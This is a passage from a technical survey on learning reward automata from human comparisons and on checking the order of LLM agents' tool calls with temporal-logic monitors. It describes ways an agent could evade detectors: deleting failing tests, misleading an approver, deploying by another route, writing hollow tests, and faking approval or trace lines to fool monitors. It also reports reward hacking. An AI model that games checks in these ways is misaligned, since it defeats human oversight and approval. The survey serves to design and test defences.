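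*RSPO* (2026) separates guidance from the goal differently. It warns that inaccurate step rewards can conflict with the outcome reward, so it uses step rewards to guide exploration and the outcome reward to decide what the agent finally learns. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it reports gains of 5.5% over GRPO and 12% over PPO. The results from these systems support parts of the combined design, but none of the papers tests that design with an automaton learned from comparisons.

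### The automaton produces comparisons for the network

An automaton inferred from exact comparisons can rank runs but doesn't say how much reward each should get. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, show how a network can turn such a ranking into numbers. The designer supplies the automaton, and the method then scores each run $\tau$ by

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s N_s(\tau) - w_d\, d(\tau)$$

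where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals completed in the right order and $d$ is the distance to the next one. With $w_s = 100$ and $w_d = 1$, a run that has completed two subgoals and is seven squares from the third scores 193. A run that has completed one and is next to the second scores 99.

The method uses these scores only to decide which run is better. It then trains a reward network by minimising

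$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - [\hat R(\tau_{\text{better}}) - \hat R(\tau_{\text{worse}})]\bigr)$$

where $\hat R$ is the network's total discounted reward for a run. The loss falls to zero once the better run leads by the margin $m$. The resulting numbers preserve the order, but their size depends on $m$ and on how the network generalises, so they don't measure how much anyone cares about the difference.

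In the static version, the network learns once from random runs, and the agent then trains on the network's rewards. The dynamic version alternates between training the agent and training the network. The agent produces new runs, the automaton ranks them, and the network learns from the new ranking.

Alinejad and colleagues tested both versions on four grids of 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 squares, a terrain task with 20 positions, and a simulated warehouse whose state had 12 numbers. The warehouse automaton had six states. The baselines included a handwritten reward, a reward machine and a method based on temporal logic. Both versions learned more efficiently than all the baselines on the terrain and warehouse tasks. The dynamic version did best on two of the grids, and both versions were competitive on the other two. The method also worked when positions on the grids were continuous.

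In a variant of the method, an agent trained on a simpler version of the task supplies a value for each automaton transition. The researchers checked this scoring on 200 partial runs of a dungeon game. When a trained agent continued from runs that scored above the median, it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest.

These results don't show that learning from comparisons caused the improvement. The scores use the distance to the next subgoal, which the handwritten reward and the reward machine didn't include, so the distance may explain much of the gain. The paper also gives two different sets of rewards for its reward machine, which makes that baseline hard to assess. The proof that the agent learns a nearly optimal policy assumes that the automaton's preferences match the true goal. A wrong transition in the automaton would produce thousands of consistently wrong comparisons.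 Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that building automata for large environments can be difficult.

A related idea already works with language-model agents. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) replays each run through a gate, a program that checks tool calls against a policy, and defines the reward as

$$r(\tau) = u(\tau) - \lambda\, v(\tau)$$

where $u$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $v$ is the number of calls the gate would deny, and $\lambda$ is a penalty. The method doesn't optimise this number directly. It treats a run without violations as better than a run with violations on the same task, and one version of the training fine-tunes the agent only on successful runs without violations. The designer doesn't have to choose $\lambda$, but the method also ignores whether a run broke one rule or ten.

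### Copying a network into an automaton

If people have trained a reward network on a few hundred comparisons, an L\* learner could put its thousands of questions to the network, which answers quickly, instead of to people, who would tire. The network's scores also form a consistent ranking, as REMAP requires. But almost every trace would get a slightly different score, and REMAP gives traces separate states if they have different values. The designer would have to group the scores into a few levels, and a badly placed boundary could create meaningless states.

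Research on extracting automata from recurrent networks gives some idea of how well such copies work. The most relevant measure is fidelity, the share of test sequences on which the copy and the network agree. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) distinguishes it from accuracy, the share on which the copy gives the right answer. A copy with high fidelity will still be inaccurate if the network is inaccurate.

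*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) extracts automata with a method based on exact learning that needs no knowledge of the network's internal design. For networks that behave like small automata, the extracted automata generally matched them on more than 99% of sequences, and extraction took seconds or tens of seconds. Counterexamples found during extraction could reveal wrong patterns that the network had learned. In one failed case, the extracted automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data. The researchers suspected that no small automaton could represent what that network had learned.

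Other studies found high but uneven fidelity. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, obtained faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) reports an average fidelity of 94.29%, with results from 82% to over 95%. Its tests included artificial languages and film reviews.

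Extraction can also be unstable. In *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023), it produced a stable automaton in 8 of 10 cases for a tensor recurrent network, 6 for an LSTM (a recurrent network designed to remember for longer) and 5 for a plain recurrent network. Some extracted automata had so many states that simplifying them took a very long time. Stopping training as soon as the network classified everything correctly made the automata unstable. Merrill and Tsilivis also found that further training helped extraction, because it compressed the network's internal states.

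These networks classified sequences. A reward model trained on people's comparisons may be harder to copy, especially if it takes images as input and someone first has to turn each run into a trace.

Even 94% fidelity to the neural reward model may not be enough for an audit. If the agent trains on the network's rewards while people inspect the automaton, the agent can exploit traces on which the two disagree, and the inspection won't reveal the problem. Training the agent on the automaton's rewards avoids this. Proofs about the automaton then apply to the reward the agent receives, but the agent loses whatever the automaton failed to capture from the network.

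Researchers can also extract an automaton from an agent's behaviour. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact state machines from traces of language-model agents and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. Such a machine describes what agents usually do, so it would need a separate source of preferences to serve as a reward.

### Checking the order of events while the agent works

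An automaton can also monitor the trained agent instead of being used in training. It checks each tool call and flags or blocks any that breaks a rule about order, while a neural reward model handles everything else. Researchers usually write these rules in temporal logic, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that checks every proposed tool call before it runs. If an agent tries to look up an order before confirming the customer's identity, Agent-C rejects the call and makes the model generate another. They tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the rules, and utility is the share that also complete the task:

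| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its formal rules, so perfect conformance shows that enforcement works, but doesn't show that the rules include everything the company wants. The increase in utility is more informative, because it shows that strict rules don't have to make an agent less useful. Some rules need more than the history of calls. To check that a refund goes to the original payment method, Kamath and colleagues look up the order in the shop's records. An ordinary automaton could use the result as a proposition, "payment method matches", but someone would have to program the check.

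Monitoring is much less precise when the records are poor. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs. The rules require approval before an agent takes an irreversible action, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data outside, or changes a device or setting. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in one collection. In another, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, a monitor with the second collection's rates would raise more than 400 false alarms for every attack it caught.

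The runs rarely recorded approvals, so the rules mostly flagged risky actions whether or not anyone had approved them. In the banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate banking involves payments too. Kekatos and colleagues got more precise results when the trace contained relevant details, such as where the agent had found a payee's name. They propose logging twelve kinds of information to support such checks.

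A monitor also has to interpret text. *MENTOR* (2026) enforces temporal rules on tool calls, but it uses a language model to label tasks and some tool outputs because they are in ordinary language. This brings back the problem of unreliable detectors, even when the rules are exact.

### Temporal rules as training rewards

The same rules can both check a finished agent and train a new one. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule $i$ a weight $w_i$ and score a run by the share of the weight it satisfies:

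$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{violated}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This score gives partial credit for following some of the rules, but it also allows trade-offs. If "approval before deployment" has weight 5 and the other rules have a total weight of 5, a run that skips only the approval still scores 0.5.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on 300 examples. Half of the reward came from the rules, a quarter from the answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference run.

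| Test | Correct answers before | After | Rule score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns left out of training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Known patterns with new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls also fell from 50.5 to 9.1. This is direct evidence that rules about order can help train a language-model agent, and that the agent can apply what it learns to new patterns. But the tools only did simple arithmetic, the researchers trained a single small model, and the other half of the reward may have contributed to the gains. On tasks with deeply nested loops, the model still got no answers right after training. A program derived the rules from reference runs, but Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that in practice experts would have to write them, and that they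 didn't study how people make mistakes when writing them.

Their tests of untrained models show why checking only the answer is not enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of answers right but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent tried again, improved the rule scores of five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations gave the worst scores for four of the seven, because the agent had no chance to recover. Ending a run early can therefore prevent further violations but leave a task half finished, which may cause harm if some actions are irreversible.

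### A software agent that deploys code

Consider an agent that fixes a program and must run the tests, get a person's approval and then deploy the new version. Three working states are enough:

| From | Tests pass | Tests fail or code changes | Approval granted | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untested | tested | untested | untested | violation |
| tested | tested | untested | approved | violation |
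| approved | approved | untested | approved | deployed |

A designer could easily forget the column for changed code. Suppose the tests pass, a manager approves the change, and the agent then edits one more file and deploys. The automaton moves from "tested" to "approved", back to "untested" and then to "violation". Without that column, it would accept the deployment even though nobody had tested or approved the last edit. The designer could find the omission by asking people to compare this run with one in which the agent edits the file before running the tests.

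If the designer uses the automaton to reward passing the tests, the same column creates a loop like the one for picking up coffee, because the agent can change a comment and run the tests again for another reward. The designer can take the reward back whenever a change undoes the passed tests, or give it only once. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to use image tools, gives its bonus once, for the first correct use of a tool such as "rotate". An automaton needs extra states to record that it has already given the reward.

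The division of labour is fairly natural here. The automaton blocks any deployment that would lead to "violation", and a neural model scores the code's clarity and the explanation the agent gives the manager. The software already logs tool calls, so some propositions cost almost nothing, but an agent might still find ways around them:

| Proposition | Source | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|
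| tests pass | result of the test command | delete the failing tests |
| approval granted | approval system | give the manager a misleading summary |
| deployment | call to the deployment tool | copy the files to the server by another route |
| the tests are meaningful | a person or model that reads them | write tests that look thorough but check little |

Logs don't record whether the tests are meaningful. A program can provide some evidence by inserting small bugs into the code and counting how many the tests catch, but those bugs may differ from the ones that matter. A language model can read the tests, but the agent might learn to satisfy this additional judge without writing meaningful tests.

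### Whether the detectors would hold up

A detector that works well on ordinary runs may fail when an agent is rewarded for fooling it. *Thinking with Programming Vision* reports such reward hacking during training, with agents increasing their rewards in ways that conflicted with the designers' goal. Even rare tricks are likely to turn up in training. If an agent stumbled on a trick in one in every 1,000 runs, it would find it about five times in the 4,800 runs Elkoussy and Perez used for training, and GRPO would then make it more likely to use the trick again.

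Detectors can be fragile even when agents haven't trained against them, as the recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues studied show. In one attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted data. The monitor counted the first call as an approval, so it raised no alarm. Early versions of the detectors searched for keywords in tools' names, so they also mistook some read-only tools for approvals.

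The researchers then tested an attack on a rule that checked where information had come from. Adding one false line to the trace defeated the simple version of the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each piece of information to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without causing more false alarms. The deployment agent's approval detector should therefore read the approval system's own record of who approved which version, rather than rely on a message containing the word "approved".

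It also helps if the agent cannot make the decision itself. *MarkovSim* (2026) uses language-model agents to set up engineering simulations and a state machine to control the workflow. A planning agent can ask an engineer to review its plan, but the plan moves to the next phase only after the engineer approves it. Software can enforce the same rule for deployment by denying the agent permission to approve its own work or copy files to the server.

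Permissions can't ensure that the tests are meaningful, because the agent needs permission to write them. The designer could keep one check out of the reward, such as whether the tests catch a set of inserted bugs that the agent never sees. If the agent's reward rises during training but its tests catch no more of these bugs, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the detectors without testing the code any better.

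## Testing whether the method has scaled

Hsiung and colleagues judged REMAP by whether the learned automaton matched the true one, and by how much reward an agent lost by training on the learned one. Both measures require the true automaton. A designer who had it would not need to ask people for comparisons, so a claim of success on a real task needs other measures.

The same difficulty affects every kind of learned reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between two reward functions, and reported that a small distance from the true reward predicts low regret. But *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that people learn rewards when they can't write the true one down. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures would be undefined if humans had given the preferences.

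### Predicting comparisons the learner hasn't seen

The cheapest substitute is to set some comparisons aside, learn from the rest, and count how often the automaton predicts the ones set aside.

Ties can inflate this score. Suppose 5% of runs deliver the coffee, and people call two runs equal when both succeed or both fail. An automaton that never gives a reward calls every pair equal, and it is right on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of random pairs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that treats ties separately, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

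$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ those that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 to 1. With $P = 60$, $Q = 10$, $X_0 = 10$ and $Y_0 = 5$, it is about 0.65. The automaton that never gives a reward has no score, because the formula divides by zero.

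In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the coefficient made them 41% more likely to pick a reward that trained a good agent. The study used only one small test domain.

Rare events also have little effect on overall accuracy. If only 1% of the comparisons involve a broken decoration, an automaton that ignores decorations loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, so the designer needs a separate test set for such events.

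The most serious problem is that an agent may produce runs unlike any in the test set. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained neural reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained agents on the learned rewards:

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
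|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was always better, so the robot moved it towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it. An automaton can fail similarly. The coffee automaton with the rewarded loop could predict every comparison of ordinary deliveries, because those runs never include picking up a second cup.

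A more accurate reward model also doesn't always lead to better results after training. Among eight strong reward models listed in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the one with the lowest benchmark score (55.5) produced the best language model after PPO training, with a score of 60.7. The one with the highest benchmark score (68.5) produced a language model that scored 59.8. The results after training were so close that their order may be chance, but 13 extra points on the benchmark brought no visible benefit. In Bewley and colleagues' tests, reward trees predicted preferences better than networks on two of the three flying tasks, but agents trained on the trees did no better.

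Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a reason. Ranking accuracy counts all errors equally, but they prove that, in a simplified model of training, errors about outputs the agent is initially very unlikely to produce have little effect. They designed versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much harm each error does. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though the correlation could still be weak.

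*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues for judging a reward by how it ranks runs, because training agents takes a lot of compute and a trained agent shows only which runs the reward ranks highest. This argument holds if the test runs are numerous and diverse enough. To meet this condition, the designer should train at least one agent on the learned automaton, add its runs to the test set, and ask people to compare them with ordinary runs.

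### Rating the trained agent

People can also watch the trained agent and judge how well it did. BASALT, a Minecraft competition, used this approach for tasks that are hard to specify. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) argues that any other measure would probably need a formal specification. Contractors watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. According to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the ranking of agents became reasonably stable only after thousands of these comparisons.

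Many methods train an agent and a reward model together, and the agent may do well partly because of the order in which it saw different versions of the reward, so its good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the learned reward and training new agents on it from scratch. With the HalfCheetah robot, training the original agent for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that agent but made the new agents worse. They suspect that the longer training meant most comparisons came from good runs, so the reward model learned little about the poor runs that a new agent produces early in training.

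Testing an automaton should therefore include training several new agents from scratch on its final version. Some should train in an altered environment, such as the office building with a second door, because an automaton that rewards arriving without coffee looks correct when the building has only one door.

### Stability and planted faults

If the automaton reflects what people want, learning it again from slightly different data should give nearly the same result. The designer can leave out a random fifth of the comparisons, or all of one person's answers, and run the learner again. The states have no names, so the designer should compare the two automata's behavior rather than their diagrams. A program can do this by estimating how often the two rank a random pair of runs differently. About 740 pairs are enough to estimate this rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence,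 and no person has to look at them.

REMAP needs a different procedure because it can't proceed without answers to its queries. The designer would have to repeat the whole session, preferably with another person.

A stable result can still contain an error that every sample shares. For example, if the list of propositions has no entry for the meeting room, every new automaton will leave out meetings.

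To test whether people can find errors, a researcher can plant faults in some automata, for instance by removing a requirement for approval, and ask auditors who don't know about the changes to look for problems. The set should also include sound automata so that the researcher can count false alarms.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this on language models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the agent. Researchers working on automata should therefore test auditors with and without a cycle search, rather than assume that finding loops will improve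 audits.

The agent's success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent identified up to 86.6% of behaviours in models trained on documents describing them, but the tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. Faults planted in an automaton should therefore resemble those that learning produces. A researcher could create such faults by giving the learner a few wrong answers or withholding a proposition.

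The researcher also has to check that each planted fault has an effect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. With an automaton, a program can prove that a fault changes the reward for some trace, but the researcher has to train an agent to find out whether the fault changes the agent's behaviour. Even a well-run audit provides no evidence about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

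### A fair trial against a network

To show that the automaton itself helps, researchers need to compare it with two versions of a neural model that takes the whole run as input. One version should receive the same propositions as the automaton, so any difference comes from the automaton and its learner. The other should receive raw observations, which tests the automaton approach as a whole, including the designer's work on the propositions.

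All the learners should get the same human answers. This is hard to do with REMAP, because a network would learn little from many of the questions REMAP asks. Researchers could run the trial once with a fixed set of comparisons between ordinary runs, using an automaton learner that accepts such a set. They could then run it again with a fixed number of human hours, letting each learner choose its questions. For REMAP, those hours must include the time people spend checking proposed automata.

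The designers should choose the propositions and detectors before they see any comparisons. Otherwise, they can look at a comparison that the automaton gets wrong, add a proposition such as "in the meeting room", and report a perfect fit. They may revise the propositions later, but then they need new test comparisons.

The test should also count the time people spend naming the events and building the detectors. If that takes 20 hours, the network that reads raw observations should get 20 extra hours of human answers, which is 4,800 comparisons at 15 seconds each.

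*BEDD* (2023), a dataset built from BASALT, sets similar rules for comparing agents. Researchers may not modify the environments, any simplification of the actions must apply to every method, and human judges score the agents in test worlds kept out of training. In the 2021 BASALT competition, the organisers also retrained agents, using up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, and checked that the retrained agents behaved like the originals.

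Finally, the tasks should differ in one measure of size at a time. Researchers could start with five states, eight propositions, short traces, perfect detectors and a program as the teacher. They would then raise only the number of states to ten and twenty, return to five, and raise only the number of propositions by adding irrelevant events. If they went straight from OfficeWorld to a kitchen robot with a human teacher and the method failed, they couldn't tell whether the detectors or the teacher caused the failure.

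### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose the automaton predicts 80% of held-out comparisons and the network 75%. To detect this difference, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.80 - 0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

test comparisons. The value 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference between equally good methods to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation assumes that each method gets its own comparisons, so the total is 2,180, or about nine hours of human work at 15 seconds each. A difference of two points, 80% against 78%, would take about 6,500 comparisons per method.

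Testing both methods on the same comparisons requires fewer comparisons than testing each on a separate set. If only the automaton is right on 10% and only the network is right on 5%, about 470 in total are enough to detect the difference in accuracy.

Human errors further increase the number of comparisons needed. If the methods would score 80% and 75% against error-free answers but people choose the wrong run 10% of the time, the measured scores fall to 74% and 70%. Detecting this smaller gap of four points takes about 1,970 comparisons per method.

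The formula also treats every comparison as independent. Fifty runs can form 1,225 pairs, but one unusual run affects 49 of them. It's safer to use new runs for each pair.

These numbers apply to one task, and a learner that does well on one may fail on the next. If the two methods were equally good overall, one would still win every task about 6% of the time with five tasks, and about 3% of the time with six. Researchers therefore need at least six tasks at each size to meet the usual 5% significance threshold, even if the automaton wins every time.

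By the same formula, researchers need about 36 audits in each group to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 50%.

### Between a gridworld and the real task

Simulated manipulation is a sensible next step. The robot-arm tasks in Meta-World need only small automata, but their events can be ambiguous, as when a gripper half holds an object. Researchers could first detect events from the simulator's memory and later from camera images. Any drop in performance after the switch would come from the detectors. Researchers could also hide Meta-World's handwritten rewards from the learner and the designers, then use those rewards to calculate regret and check whether the substitute measures would have predicted it.

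Crafting worlds test longer tasks. In one such world, Craftium, Creus Castanver and colleagues trained an agent to mine a diamond. The world differs from run to run, and researchers could add tools and alternative recipes to increase the number of states. *BEDD* includes a task with a concrete reward function, obtaining a diamond shovel, and others that only people can judge. A method that does well on the shovel task and badly on the others probably has trouble with human answers, not with Minecraft.

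Logs of tool use by language-model agents come closest to real work. They contain many kinds of events, and people have real preferences about their order, such as approval before deployment. Such logs would test whether the method can handle large alphabets and human disagreement, but nobody has a true automaton to check the result against. Because the logs are fixed, a learner can't query sequences that never occurred, and the logs can't show whether an agent would learn to fool the detectors. Testing that requires a working copy of the tools in which an agent can train safely.

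### Signs of failure

If a finite automaton describes the task, the number of states in the learned automaton should level off as people give more answers. Steady growth suggests that the learner is adding states to fit mistaken answers. The version of L\* that Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested on faulty devices added a state after every counterexample. When errors are random, almost surely no finite automaton fits all the answers, so the experiments needed a limit on the number of rounds. The automaton may also grow because more data reveals rare branches of the task. To tell which is happening, the designer can collect new comparisons that involve the added state. The state should improve predictions of those comparisons only if it represents a real branch.

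Another warning sign is that the solver finds no automaton that fits. If the search had a limit, such as ten states, the limit may be too low. Without a limit, some automaton fits any fixed set of comparisons unless the answers contradict each other, so the designer should show people the conflicting pairs again. If they change their answers, the conflict was probably a slip. If each person is consistent and the conflict appears only when the designer combines their answers, the people want different things. If one person still ranks two runs with the same trace differently, a proposition is missing.

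A learner that may ignore some answers can return an automaton even when none fits them all, so the designer has to track how many it ignores. Suppose people answer 10% of repeated questions differently the second time, which implies an error rate of about 5%. If the best automaton contradicts 20% of the answers, human error can't explain most of the mismatch.

If a learned reward predicts preferences well but the agent behaves badly, the reward may be wrong or the agent may have failed to optimise it. To tell which, the designer can compare the learned reward's scores for the agent's run and for a recorded run that people agree is good. In all three of Tien and colleagues' tasks, the learned reward scored the failing agent above one trained on the true reward, so the reward was at fault. If an automaton makes the same error, the learner can use people's preference for the good run as a counterexample.

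If the automaton ranks the good run higher but the agent never finds it, the problem lies in training. Shang and colleagues prove that outputs with a mediocre reward can delay training for arbitrarily long. They also show that rewarding partly correct outputs can do harm if the agent is initially much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. Rewards for completing a stage carry this risk, so the designer should first try making them smaller without changing the automaton's structure.
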